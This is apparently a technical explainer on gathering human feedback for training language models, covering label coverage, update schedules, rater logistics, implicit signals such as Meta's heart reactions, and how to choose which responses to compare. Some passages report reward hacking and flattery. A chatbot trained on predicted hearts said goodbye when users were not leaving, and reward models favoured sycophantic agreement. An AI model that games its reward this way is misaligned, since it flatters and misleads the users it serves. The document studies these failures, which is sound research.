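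Coverage is how well the sampled responses span the differences that matter for the policy the developer wants. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, measure it by the variance of the responses' features. Their coverage number C is the largest ratio, across all feature directions, of the target policy's variance to that of the policy writing the responses. A higher C means worse coverage. If the only feature is whether a response has a citation, a target policy that cites in 30% of responses has a variance of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, and a policy that cites in 1% has a variance of 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099. If the second policy writes the responses, C is about 21.

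They prove that a learner limited to the starting policy's responses needs a number of labels proportional to C/ε², where ε is now the error the developer will accept. If each new batch comes from the latest policy, the number falls to roughly the larger of R²/ε² and C ln(R/ε), where R limits how far the target can be from the starting policy. With C = 1,000, R = 4 and ε = 0.1, and leaving out constants, the learner needs 100,000 labels in the first case and about 3,700 in the second. Poor coverage makes every label from the starting policy less informative, but when responses come from the latest policy, it adds to the labels needed mainly in the early rounds.

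The proof concerns direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. It also requires batches large enough, roughly in proportion to C, to give each updated policy better coverage than the last. It supports collecting labels in rounds, but it doesn't show that a group of 64 is enough. Kim, Yun and colleagues suggest making the rounds unequal, with more labels in early rounds, when coverage is poor, and in late rounds, when the policy needs precision.

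The best-controlled test of fresh responses used human labels. Bai and colleagues trained one reward model on about 44,000 comparisons of responses from their early models, and another on the same number of comparisons drawn equally from the early models, a best-of-n stage and their later policies. They then trained a 52-billion-parameter policy against each reward model, with identical settings. Crowd workers clearly preferred the policy trained using the mixed data. The benefit did not come from having more labels, since both datasets were the same size, but it may have come partly from the greater variety of the mixed data. The test also covered only helpfulness.

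The human evidence for continuous collection is weaker. In Ziegler and colleagues' results for summaries of Reddit posts, raters preferred the continuously trained policy to the fixed-batch one 64% of the time, although the paper's introduction gives 71%. The figure was 65% for news articles, and 50% and 52% for the two style tasks. These figures are noisy. In the same experiment, a policy trained with 60,000 labels beat one trained with 30,000 only 40% of the time on the Reddit posts, and it is hard to believe that the extra labels did harm. With one run per setting, some of the advantage of continuous collection could also be luck.

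### When fresh responses don't help

Fresh responses are less useful when the policy writes badly. In *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice...?*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) trained three models with DPO, either on each model's own responses or on existing responses from a public dataset. They labelled both sets with a small preference model and measured the trained models' win rates against reference responses on AlpacaEval 2.0, which a language model judges.

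| Model | Before training | After existing responses | After its own responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 24.6% | 27.7% | 34.0% |
| Zephyr-7B | 8.1% | 20.8% | 13.7% |
| Phi-2 | 5.8% | 6.0% | 4.2% |

Zephyr did better with existing responses in the first round, but with its own in the second. After a first round on existing responses, it reached 33.3% with a second round on its own responses, compared with 23.8% with another round on existing ones. Sun and colleagues infer that a model first needs varied responses and later needs good ones. This fits the coverage argument, because a weak policy rarely writes the kind of response it should learn. It is a reason to include other models' responses in the early rounds, but not a reason to keep using the starting policy's responses.

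Even a good policy can generate useless comparisons if it has stopped producing the best response. In *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Li and Yan (2025) analyse algorithms that favour responses whose quality is uncertain. In one of their examples, a prompt has three possible responses, one good and two equally bad. If the good one doesn't come up early, the algorithm can keep comparing the two bad ones, which reveals nothing about the good one. When the range of possible rewards is ten times the strength of the KL penalty, there is at least a 16% chance that this lasts for 11,000 comparisons. Li and Yan propose comparing a response from the current policy with one from the previous version.

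Refreshing the training responses helps a lot, but they don't have to come from the latest version of the model, at least while the reward model stays the same. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) varied how often they updated the copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that wrote the training responses. A fixed reward model ranked these responses to make pairs for DPO. On AlpacaEval, training only on responses from the starting model gave a win rate of 53.2%. Updating the copy every ten steps gave 81.6%, and updating it at every step gave 83.1%, a difference within the margin of error. On mathematics problems, where a program checked the answers, updating every 100 steps did as well as updating at every step. They collected no new labels, so the experiment doesn't show how often to update a reward model.

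### Fixed schedules and triggers

A developer can update the reward model at fixed intervals or wait for signs of over-optimisation. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) used both approaches but did not test them against each other. In place of a human expert, a Claude Opus model critiqued each response and scored it out of 100. The policies were Qwen3-8B, which wrote short stories, and Claude Haiku 4.5, which planned experiments in AI alignment research. A second copy of each acted as the reward model and learned to grade as the expert did.

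When Ye and Benton taught the reward model through its prompt, they updated it only when expert grades fell. After every 50 steps of policy training, they collected about 100 expert grades. If the average had fallen by at least one standard deviation since the last check, they collected fresh feedback and rewrote the prompt before continuing. They checked this often because they found over-optimisation hard to reverse. With about 3,000 expert grades, the story-writing policy achieved up to 35% of the improvement it could get by training directly on the expert's scores. Nearly all of the gain came before the second rewrite.

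When they fine-tuned the reward model instead, they updated it on a fixed schedule, every 500 or 800 steps for stories and every 250 for research plans. The story writer then achieved about 80% of the possible improvement with as little as a twentieth of the grades that direct training used, and all of it with a third. The research planner achieved the full improvement with a tenth. These runs did far better than the triggered ones, but the schedule may not be the reason, because fine-tuning changes a reward model much more thoroughly than a new prompt does.

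The study is more informative about how many grades a trigger uses. Monitoring takes 100 grades every 50 steps, or 1,000 per 500 steps, while the scheduled version that used the fewest grades needed only 1,500 for a complete update. Ye and Benton report that checking for over-optimisation and selecting prompts used most of the grades in the triggered runs.

A trigger would be even more expensive with human comparisons, because a choice contains less information than a score. If a policy wins 60% of 100 comparisons against a fixed rival, the standard error is about 5 percentage points. The difference between two such checks has a standard error of about 7 points, so a real drop of 5 points would look like noise. Reducing the standard error of the difference to 2.5 points takes about 770 comparisons per check.

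A fixed schedule can also be too slow. Ye and Benton trained one reward model on the expert's scores without the critiques, using as much data as in their most expensive schedule. The policy began to over-optimise within 200 steps of every update. Reward models trained on comparisons also output only a score, so they may need shorter intervals between updates than models that write out their reasoning. A reasonable compromise is to set a latest date for each update and to update earlier if a large, infrequent check shows the need.

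Their results also support collecting labels on new responses. When they restarted the policy and trained it against the reward model from a later round, it made the full improvement. It fell short of that with the first round's reward model, which had been trained only on responses from the starting policy.

### Fitting people into the loop

A simulated rater answers almost at once. If 16 people each made one comparison a minute, they would need 4 minutes for a group of 64 comparisons, about 21 hours for 20,000, and almost 9 days without pause for 200,000. Long or technical responses could easily take five minutes per comparison.

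| Labels | One minute each, day and night | One minute each, eight-hour days | Five minutes each, day and night |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 (one group) | 4 minutes | 4 minutes | 20 minutes |
| 20,000 | 21 hours | 2.6 days | 4.3 days |
| 25,600 (one periodic round) | 27 hours | 3.3 days | 5.6 days |
| 200,000 | 8.7 days | 26 days | 43 days |

Keeping 16 people at work day and night takes three shifts, or 48 raters, before allowing for breaks and weekends. The same 48 people working a single shift would produce as many labels per day and finish a group in 80 seconds, but no new labels would arrive for the other 16 hours. During those hours, the developer could leave expensive hardware idle or keep training the policy against an unchanging reward model, which risks over-optimisation.

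Ziegler and colleagues chose to pause. They set a minimum number of labels that had to arrive before the policy could train on its nth response:

l(n) = N₀ + (N − N₀)[1 − (1 − n/2,000,000)²]

N₀ is the number of labels collected before policy training, N is the final number, and 2,000,000 is the number of responses in the whole run. By the halfway point, the schedule requires 75% of the remaining N − N₀ labels. The policy therefore gets most of its feedback while it is changing fastest. The raters' workload is twice the average at the beginning and almost zero at the end, so a crew large enough for the start would have little to do by the end.

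To keep the raters busy, the system always had at least 1,000 requests waiting or in progress. Our 16 raters would need about an hour to clear that queue. If the policy updated after every 64 labels, each label would be for responses written about 16 updates earlier. Holding labels back for an hour of quality checks would add another 15 updates of delay. A shorter queue reduces the delay but leaves raters without work whenever the policy is slow to write new responses.

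A separate reward model makes these delays easier to tolerate. It can still learn from a late label, which correctly records which of two responses a person preferred but is less relevant than it would have been an hour earlier. Meanwhile, the policy trains on newly written responses. Lanchantin and colleagues' results suggest that a lag of about ten steps does little harm, although they measured the lag in the policy's training responses, not in human labels.

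Keeping late labels is better than discarding them, because difficult prompts and long responses take the most time to judge. Without the late labels, the data would over-represent easy comparisons and hasty raters. Recording which version of the policy wrote each response lets the developer give old comparisons less weight.

Someone also has to watch the system while it runs. In one of Ziegler and colleagues' runs, a programming error reversed the sign of the reward. The raters had instructions to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the policy learned to write nothing else. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only after training had finished. They later suggested giving every rater a way to stop the run.

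Their experiments still seem to be the closest published test of continuous collection with live raters and a reward model for language, but they retrained the reward model only about every 3,000 labels, not every 64. Nobody appears to have repeated the DeepMind comparison with people, so the case for updates every few minutes rests on simulated labels. Rounds lasting a day or two are a safer starting point, and a developer can shorten them once the quality checks are fast enough.

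Cursor runs a faster cycle with live users, but it doesn't collect comparisons. The Tab model in its code editor suggests the programmer's next edit, and users accept or reject each suggestion. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that releasing a new version and collecting data for the next training step takes 1.5 to 2 hours. They keep the cycle short because the policy learns directly from users' reactions, without a reward model, and their method gives the correct update only for suggestions from the current version. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

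Cursor later applied a similar approach to Composer, a model that carries out longer programming tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that a full cycle takes about five hours, including tests for regressions before each release. In a live trial, Composer's edits were 2.28% more likely to stay in the user's code, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. The company did not compare the five-hour cycle with a slower one, so the trial shows that rapid updating is practical but not that its speed caused the improvement.

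Composer's users usually react within an hour of an edit. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues expect slower feedback as models work alone for longer and people return only every few hours to judge a finished result. The wait could then take up most of a five-hour cycle.

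## Choosing whose feedback to use and in what form

Cursor collects feedback from people using the product for their own work, and it collects reactions instead of comparisons. These decisions are separate, since a developer could also ask users for comparisons or pay annotators to react to single responses.

### Annotators, open crowds and users

Paid annotators give the developer the most control. They follow written instructions, judge whatever prompts the developer sends, and can spend time checking facts. According to Lambert, buyers have to book specialists in mathematics or coding weeks ahead and expect to discard more of the early batches than of the later ones. Annotators also have to guess what the prompt's writer wanted. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* that the guidelines annotators follow may not reflect the priorities of everyday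 users.

Users know what they wanted and can often tell whether an answer worked, for example by running the code. They are less likely to notice a confidently stated error when they asked because they didn't know the answer. Their feedback costs almost nothing and keeps arriving, but the developer can't control its quality. *Users as Annotators* (2025) points out that users have no incentive or duty to judge consistently, and proposes inferring how attentive each user is.

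Open crowds, such as Chatbot Arena voters, fall somewhere in between. They write their own prompts and make explicit comparisons for free. However, they also decide which topics the data cover, and the responses usually come from two different models, so few of them are on-policy for any one developer.

The source of feedback may affect how much a reward model favours flattery. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used a language model to grade how far responses agreed with the user in three datasets. One was HH-RLHF, which contains choices by crowd workers whom Anthropic asked to judge as if they had written the requests. The others were Chatbot Arena votes and Community Alignment, which contains comparisons by annotators in five countries.

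| Dataset | Preferred response agreed more | Agreed equally | Agreed less | Gap between "more" and "less" when the user's moral or interpersonal claim was invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | −2.3 points |

Excluding ties, raters chose the more agreeable response about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third. Much of this is harmless, because a response should agree with a correct claim. The last column is more worrying for anyone planning to train on open votes. But the prompts and responses also differed between the datasets, so the raters may not fully explain the results.

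Every source of feedback leaves some people out. Product feedback misses people who tried the product and gave up on it, and annotators rarely represent the whole public. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) presents Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons collected in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India from samples balanced by age, gender and ethnicity. Annotators explained 44% of their choices in writing.

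Recruiting the missing people helps only if some of the responses suit them. Zhang and colleagues also surveyed 15,000 people and found that the English responses of 21 language models matched only 41% of human preferences on two broad dimensions of values. Most sets of four responses sampled from a model contained none that reflected traditional values. Some raters may also have no real opinion about the responses. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that this is common, and that developers should check for it before tailoring reward models to individual raters.

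### The loss for each form of feedback

| Form | What the developer records | Loss for the reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Side-by-side choice | Which of two responses to a prompt the rater prefers | Bradley–Terry loss |
| Thumb or emoji | Whether a single response received a reaction | Binary cross-entropy |
| Continued conversation | How satisfied the user's next message suggests they were | Ordinal regression |
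| Written correction | A better version of the response, or a description of the fault | Bradley–Terry loss, with the better version as the preferred response |
| Real-time rating | A number that a person gives while watching the policy act | Regression, such as squared error, or Bradley–Terry loss after conversion to comparisons |

With binary cross-entropy, the reward model converts its score s for one response into the probability that the user reacts, p = 1 / (1 + exp(−s)). The loss is −ln p if the user reacted and −ln(1 − p) if not. Unlike a Bradley–Terry score, this score has a fixed zero point, at which the probability of a reaction is 1/2.

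The disadvantage is that the score also depends on the rest of the conversation. A user who has just written a grateful message may leave a heart on almost any reply. In a comparison, both responses follow the same conversation, so its influence cancels out.

Han and colleagues tested how much accuracy a reward model loses when it learns from labels on single responses instead of pairs. They took Anthropic's comparisons for helpfulness, kept one random response from each pair, and labelled it 1 if the rater had chosen it and 0 otherwise. A reward model trained on these labels was only about 3% less accurate at predicting held-out choices than one trained on the pairs, and the gap shrank with more data. Real reactions are harder to learn from, because in this test a rater had judged every response and about half the labels were positive.

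### Love reactions at Meta

Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold a message to leave a heart, which Meta calls a Love reaction. Only about 0.1% of messages receive one. Han and colleagues chose this signal partly because it correlated with users returning. When the share of first-day messages with hearts was ten percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. The correlation may arise because people who already enjoy chatting both leave more hearts and return more often.

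The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model, P[Love], to predict whether a message would get a heart. They used 1 million training examples and raised the share with hearts to 10%. At the natural rate, collecting those 100,000 hearts takes about 100 million messages. On later conversations, a message that had received a heart scored higher than one that hadn't about 85% of the time.

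P[Love] was very good at predicting which versions of the chatbot people would like. Han and colleagues averaged its scores over 10,000 fixed prompts for each of ten model versions, and the averages correlated at 0.95 with changes in Love reactions in live tests. None of those versions had been trained directly to raise the score, so the result did not show what would happen if one were.

To find out, they trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. All three gave a weight of 0.7 to a helpfulness reward model and 0.3 to a safety reward model, and differed only in the weight on P[Love]. Each version then answered at least 1 million live prompts.

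| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on P[Love] | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Live Love reactions, relative to baseline | n/a | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The gains correspond to roughly 1,100 and 1,280 hearts per million prompts, up from 1,000. The 95% interval for the smaller gain is 0.7% to 18.7%, which is probably too narrow because it was calculated as if all prompts were independent, when one user may write many. The larger gain is well beyond what chance would explain.

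Han and colleagues describe the losses in helpfulness as 4% and 16%, but those percentages mean little because Bradley–Terry scores have no fixed zero point. Differences between scores are easier to interpret. A difference of 0.07 means the helpfulness model predicts that the baseline's response would be preferred about 52% of the time, and a difference of 0.25 means about 56%. Safety violations rose by more than a percentage point in both versions. Users seldom react warmly to a refusal, even a justified one, so P[Love] penalised some valid refusals, and filtering the training data barely helped.

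The most visible change was a more cheerful tone, and the largest gains were in role-playing, relationship support and casual chat. Users often leave a heart as they finish a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have one. The aggressive version learned to use endings such as "bye, sending love!" when the user wasn't leaving, and it repeatedly said goodbye to a user who was typing gibberish. Both versions trained on P[Love] also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

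Hearts therefore seem useful for comparing ordinary model versions, and perhaps as a small part of the reward for tone. P[Love] distinguished poorly between factual and false responses, so it can't replace a reward model trained on careful judgements. *CharacterFlywheel* reports similar problems with models that predict thumbs-up and continued conversation, including the kind of flattery that led OpenAI to withdraw a ChatGPT update in 2025. Han and colleagues suggest counting P[Love] only when the helpfulness score is high, but they haven't tested this.

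### Converting scores back to live rates

Raising the share of positives in the reward model's training data makes the rare outcome more common there than in real use. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026), a review of methods for rebalancing data, finds strong evidence that this makes predicted probabilities too high. In Meta's experiment, the baseline's average P[Love] score on the test prompts was 2.2%, although only about 0.1% of its live messages received a heart.

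The correction is easiest in odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. The odds of a heart were 0.1/0.9 = 0.111 in the training data and 0.001/0.999 = 0.001 in live traffic. Raising the positives from 0.1% to 10% therefore multiplied the odds by 111, and the correction divides each prediction's odds by the same number:

live odds = predicted odds / 111

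A prediction of 30% has odds of 0.3/0.7 = 0.43. Dividing these odds by 111 gives 0.0039, or a probability of about 0.4%. The statistics notes *Rare Events* give an equivalent correction, which here subtracts ln 111, or 4.7, from the score before converting it to a probability.

A developer who wants an average rate has to correct each prediction before averaging. Predictions of 2% and 60% become 0.02% and 1.33%, which average 0.68%. Correcting the average of the original predictions, 31%, would give only 0.40%.

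The correction subtracts 4.7 from every response's score, so it doesn't change which response scores higher. It can still change policy training if the developer adds the probability to other rewards, because most corrected probabilities would be far below 1% and would have much less effect at the same weight. If the developer uses the score itself as the reward, the correction makes no difference.

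Liu (2026) explains in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* that the formula is exact only if rebalancing changes only the share of positives. Sampling at random from the messages with hearts and from those without meets this condition, but adding synthetic positives doesn't. In Liu's tests on tabular data, the formula did not correct models trained on synthetic examples, but refitting the probabilities on held-out data did. Held-out messages with hearts at their natural rate are also a useful check for a reward model.

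### Why silence isn't a negative label

P[Love] treats the other 99.9% of messages as negative examples. That is correct for predicting hearts, but it would be a mistake for the developer to read the prediction as a measure of satisfaction, because people who like a response usually do nothing.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, separate the two causes of a reaction. Let p be the chance that a user likes a response and t the chance that this user would act on it, for example by copying the text. A reaction requires both, so its probability is p × t. If the user stays silent, the chance that they liked the response anyway is

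q = p(1 − t) / (1 − pt)

Suppose users like 80% of responses and leave a heart on 0.1%, only ever on responses they like. Then the probability t that a user who likes a response leaves a heart is 0.00125, and the probability q that a user who leaves no heart liked the response is 79.98%. This is barely below 80%, so the lack of a heart is almost no evidence of dislike. If half of all satisfied users left a heart, q would be 67%, and the lack of one would be stronger evidence of dislike.

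The fraction of satisfied users who leave a heart, t, also varies with the kind of response. Suppose users like 80% of factual answers and 60% of consoling messages, but leave a heart on only 0.05% of the factual answers they like, compared with 0.5% of the consoling messages they like. Consoling messages then receive hearts 7.5 times as often, even though users like fewer of them. A policy trained on hearts would learn to console users who had asked for facts.

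In the method that Wang and colleagues propose, one network estimates p and another estimates t. Each silent response counts as partly liked and partly disliked, in the proportions q and 1 − q:

loss = −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p)

On three datasets, the resulting reward models explained 31%, 52% and 79% of the variation in the true labels, compared with 12%, 15% and 55% for models that treated silence as dislike. The researchers simulated the reactions from existing ratings, so nobody has shown that the method recovers the preferences of real users who stayed silent.

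A more basic difficulty is that the data reveal only the product of two proportions: the share of users who like a response and the share of those users who react to it. A response that 80% of users like, and 0.1% of those react to, gets as many reactions as one that 40% like and 0.2% of those react to. The proof that the method is unbiased assumes that the estimated proportions are correct.

Thumbs-down buttons don't solve the problem, because unhappy users may be more likely to press them. If 80% of responses satisfy people but dissatisfied users are ten times as likely to react, only 29% of ratings will be positive. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) cites a deployment where estimated quality was 34% from raw feedback and 83% after correction. In the paper's simulations, raw averages were off by 25 to 43 percentage points. Statistical models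 without outside information about response rates were still off by 22 to 33 points, but rough information about those rates reduced the error to between 4 and 13 points.

The bias can also run the other way. *BlenderBot 3* (2022) reports that users liked 4.0% of the messages from the larger version of Meta's early public chatbot and flagged about 2.5%. A developer has to measure the bias for each product, and the most direct way is to have paid raters judge a random sample of the messages that users didn't rate. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023) describes how Meta combined the two sources for BlenderBot by having crowd workers annotate conversations that the public had already rated.

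### Learning from the user's next message

Users who never press a feedback button may still write "that's wrong" or ask for more detail. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify 10,000 follow-up messages from a public collection of chatbot conversations. About 82% expressed no opinion of the previous response, 17% were negative and 1% were positive.

To find more positive examples, the researchers also counted relevant follow-up questions as a sign of engagement. They dropped the neutral messages and sorted the remaining 186,000 examples into four levels: rejection (1), correction of an error (2), engagement (3) and explicit satisfaction (4). Their ordinal regression loss uses the order of these levels without assuming that they are equally far apart. The reward model predicts the probabilities that the level is above 1, above 2 and above 3, and the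 loss adds up the binary cross-entropy for each. The final score is 1 plus the sum of the three probabilities, so probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1 give a score of 2.6.

The 8-billion-parameter reward model matched or beat several conventional ones on some benchmarks, including a difficult test of resistance to misleading style, but did worse than most on RewardBench. Drawing the same amount of data from ten times as many users consistently improved the results, which gives product feedback an advantage over a small team of annotators.

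How the messages are classified strongly affects the reward model. Users often complain when a model correctly refuses a request, so Peng and colleagues relabelled 572 such cases. This raised the share of tests in which the smaller reward model favoured a correct refusal from 28.5% to 90.4%, but lowered its accuracy on harmless requests, where the right response was to help, from 97.0% to 72.0%. Counting follow-up questions as positive is also risky, since a question may mean that the first answer was incomplete.

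Written corrections contain more information because the user explains what was wrong. If a user edits the response, the developer can treat the edited version as preferred to the original. This is less safe when the model writes a second response after a complaint. If a user says "I meant the river, not the bank", the second response is better because the model has new information, and the first may have been a reasonable reading of the prompt. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, tested whether models improve more when training uses the content of such feedback as well as whether it is positive or negative. Using the content helped on short questions written by people but not on longer, more complex ones.

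### Turning real-time ratings into comparisons

Ratings on a scale can arrive faster than comparisons, but people's standards shift while they watch. Ji and Chen (2025), in *Pref-GUIDE*, studied recordings of 50 people who continuously rated agents learning three visual control tasks: bowling, finding treasure, and hide and seek. Each person rated for 5 or 10 minutes per task. Similar behaviour often received very different ratings at different times, perhaps because people first rewarded an agent for exploring and later expected it to reach the goal.

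Ji and Chen therefore compared only ratings made close together. They took ten consecutive ratings, covering about five seconds, and formed all 45 possible pairs. In each pair, they treated the clip with the higher rating as preferred, or counted the pair as a tie if the ratings differed by less than 5% of the total range. On a scale from −1 to 1, ratings of 0.30 and 0.60 give a preference, while 0.30 and 0.36 count as a tie. A Bradley–Terry reward model can train on ties with a target probability of 0.5.

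Ji and Chen trained one reward model per person and used it to continue the agent's training after the person had stopped rating. With the 15 people who had done best on cognitive tests, this worked better than predicting the raw ratings in all three tasks. With all 50, it did slightly worse in the treasure task. They then had all 50 reward models vote on each pair and used the average vote as the target. This gave good results with either group, and in two of the tasks the agents outperformed ones trained on expert-designed rewards.

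The ratings came from real people, but the experiments used control tasks, not language. The method also depends on consecutive clips showing the same task. Ten consecutive ratings in a chat would usually be for answers to different prompts, so comparing them wouldn't be valid. The closest equivalent for language would be one person rating several responses to the same prompt in quick succession.

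## Choosing which responses to compare

A policy can generate many responses to one prompt, but a rater usually compares only two. Sixteen responses make 120 possible pairs, and labeling many of them would add little information because the two responses have the same content or one is plainly worse. In continuous collection, the reward model has already been trained on the latest labels, so the developer can use it to pick an informative pair.

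### Asking where the scoring heads disagree

A reward model ends in a scoring head, a small component that turns the main network's representation of a response into a score. Asghari and colleagues added 100 extra heads, which increased the number of parameters by less than 5%. Their rule has five steps:

1. The policy writes 16 responses to a prompt.
2. The main network processes each response, and each of the 100 heads scores it.
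3. For each of the 120 pairs, the Bradley–Terry formula turns each head's two scores into a probability that the rater will choose the first response.
4. The rater compares the pair whose 100 probabilities have the largest variance.
5. Every head trains on the new label.

All the heads learn from the same labels, so their differences come from random starting values. Each head adds the outputs of two small networks that both start with random values. One network never changes, and the other learns to correct it. The correction works on responses similar to the labelled ones, but much of the fixed network's random output remains on unfamiliar responses, so the heads disagree there.

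Take three heads and three pairs of responses:

| Pair | Head 1 | Head 2 | Head 3 | Average | Variance | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 bits |
| C and D | 10% | 50% | 90% | 50% | 0.107 | 0.35 bits |
| E and F | 95% | 97% | 99% | 97% | 0.0003 | 0.01 bits |

The average prediction is 50% for both A–B and C–D, but only C–D is worth labelling. All three heads give A and B an equal chance of winning, so neither outcome would be evidence for one head over another. For C–D, suppose the three heads are equally credible beforehand. If the rater chooses C, head 3's credibility rises from 33% to 60% and head 1's falls to 7%.

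The last column shows a related measure, which Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, use to choose comparisons. It is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the separate predictions, where

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

For C and D, this is 1 − 0.65 = 0.35 bits. Subtracting the second term removes the uncertainty that would remain even if the developer knew which head was right.

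The DeepMind rule uses the variance of the probabilities, not of the scores. If the score gap between two responses is 4 under one head and 8 under another, both heads predict the same winner, with probabilities of 98.2% and 99.97%. A single label would provide little evidence about which head is more accurate, so the rule gives this disagreement little weight.

In one of the paper's examples, the prompt asks whether a comment about water-rich foods is positive or negative. The pair with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", while the pair with the highest was "positive" and "Neutral." The heads had not yet learned from any labels, so the rule only found responses that the network represented differently. Even this avoids collecting labels for near-duplicates.

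With simulated labels, choosing pairs this way did better than continuous collection with random pairs, and it contributed to the tenfold reduction in labels compared with fixed-batch collection. The more complex scoring head does not seem to explain the gain, because it did not improve the other procedures. However, the policy trains on the same pairs that the rater compares, so some of the gain may come from training it on responses that differ more from each other, rather than from a better reward model.

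### Predicted best against predicted worst

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) tested a range of selection rules on responses from 30 open-weight language models. An ensemble of scoring heads gave each response an average score and a standard deviation. A large language model supplied the labels in place of people.

Suppose response A scores 2.0 ± 0.2, B scores −1.0 ± 0.2, and C and D both score 0.5 ± 1.0. If each score may be off by one standard deviation, the chance that C beats D could be anywhere from 12% to 88%, while the chance that A beats B is between 93% and 97%. The rules lead to different comparisons:

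| Rule | What it looks for | Likely pair |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Nothing | Any |
| Infomax | The widest range of plausible win probabilities | C and D |
| Double Thompson sampling | The top response in each of two random draws of plausible scores | A and either C or D |
| Double reversed Thompson sampling | The top response in one random draw and the bottom response in another | A and B |
| DeltaUCB | The highest plausible win probability | A and B |
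| Best against worst | The highest and lowest scores after a judge has assessed every response | The judge's best and worst |

The last rule needs judgements of all 30 responses, but the others need only one comparison per prompt.

Melikidze and colleagues proposed double reversed Thompson sampling and DeltaUCB, which gave the best results overall and matched or beat earlier methods with as little as one sixth of the data. This is surprising if the aim is to gain information, because the heads can already predict which response will win. But much of the evaluation used DPO, in which each pair shows the policy what to write and what to avoid, and a large difference in quality makes that contrast clearer. Melikidze and colleagues also report better reward models, perhaps because a judge rarely mislabels pairs that differ so much in quality.

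A developer with a separate reward model can pursue both aims. As in the DeepMind procedure, the rater can compare the most uncertain pair while the policy also trains on the highest- and lowest-scoring responses, which requires no additional label. Looking for large gaps may also help less when all 16 responses come from one policy, because they usually resemble each other more than responses from 30 different models do.

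### Making the policy write something new

Selection is limited to responses the policy has generated. If a better kind of response appears once in 1,000 attempts, a sample of 16 will include it only 1.6% of the time. An exploration bonus changes the training objective so that the policy produces rare or uncertain responses more often.

Li, Oh and Li (2025) show in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* that an earlier theoretical form of this idea has no effect under the usual KL penalty. That form added a bonus to the reward model's training objective for making a high value achievable. But the zero point of the scores is arbitrary, so training can obtain the whole bonus by raising every score equally, which leaves the policy unchanged. The methods built on this theory worked in practice because their developers used approximations that changed the bonus.

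The simplest form of the replacement is

bonus = −Σ π₀(y) π(y)

where π₀(y) and π(y) are the probabilities that the starting model and the current policy write response y, and the sum runs over all responses. If the starting model writes one response 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, the bonus pushes down the probability of the common one nine times as hard. Li and colleagues apply it only to responses that lost their comparison, to avoid discouraging good ones.

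In three rounds of training with a reward model as the judge, the new bonuses raised a Mistral model's win rate against its starting version from 78.4% to between 79.7% and 81.0%. For a Llama model, the rate rose from 73.1% to between 74.3% and 75.0%. The benefit was larger on mathematics problems that the starting model had failed to solve in two attempts. After the model trained on these problems, with a program checking its answers, the share of test problems it solved at least once in 16 attempts rose from 56.9% to about 62%. This fits the purpose of the bonus, since good answers to the training problems were rare.

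Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, base their bonus on the comparisons collected so far. Let ψ be the difference between the two responses' features, as a list of numbers. The uncertainty about a new pair is

b = γ √(ψᵀ V⁻¹ ψ)

where V is a matrix that adds up ψψᵀ over past comparisons, plus a small starting amount, and γ sets the scale. Suppose the only features are length and citations. After 99 comparisons between responses that differ by one unit of length and 3 between responses that differ by one citation, V has 100 and 4 on its diagonal, if the starting amount is 1. Without the scale, the uncertainty is 1/√100 = 0.1 for length and 1/√4 = 0.5 for citations. The real features are 512 numbers computed from a language model's internal representation of each response.

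The value b strengthens the push towards responses that the policy has made less likely while their quality is still uncertain. When a reward model supplied the labels, the win rate on held-out prompts after three rounds was 74.1%, compared with 72.5% for plain DPO and 72.9% and 73.2% for two earlier bonuses. In programming, where tests determined the preferred response, the policy solved 18.8% of medium-difficulty problems, compared with 14.5% for plain DPO.

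The uncertainty measure may not have caused these gains. Zhang and colleagues set γ so that a typical b was about 0.02, which in their formula changes the strength of the push by at most 2%.

### Choosing prompts as well

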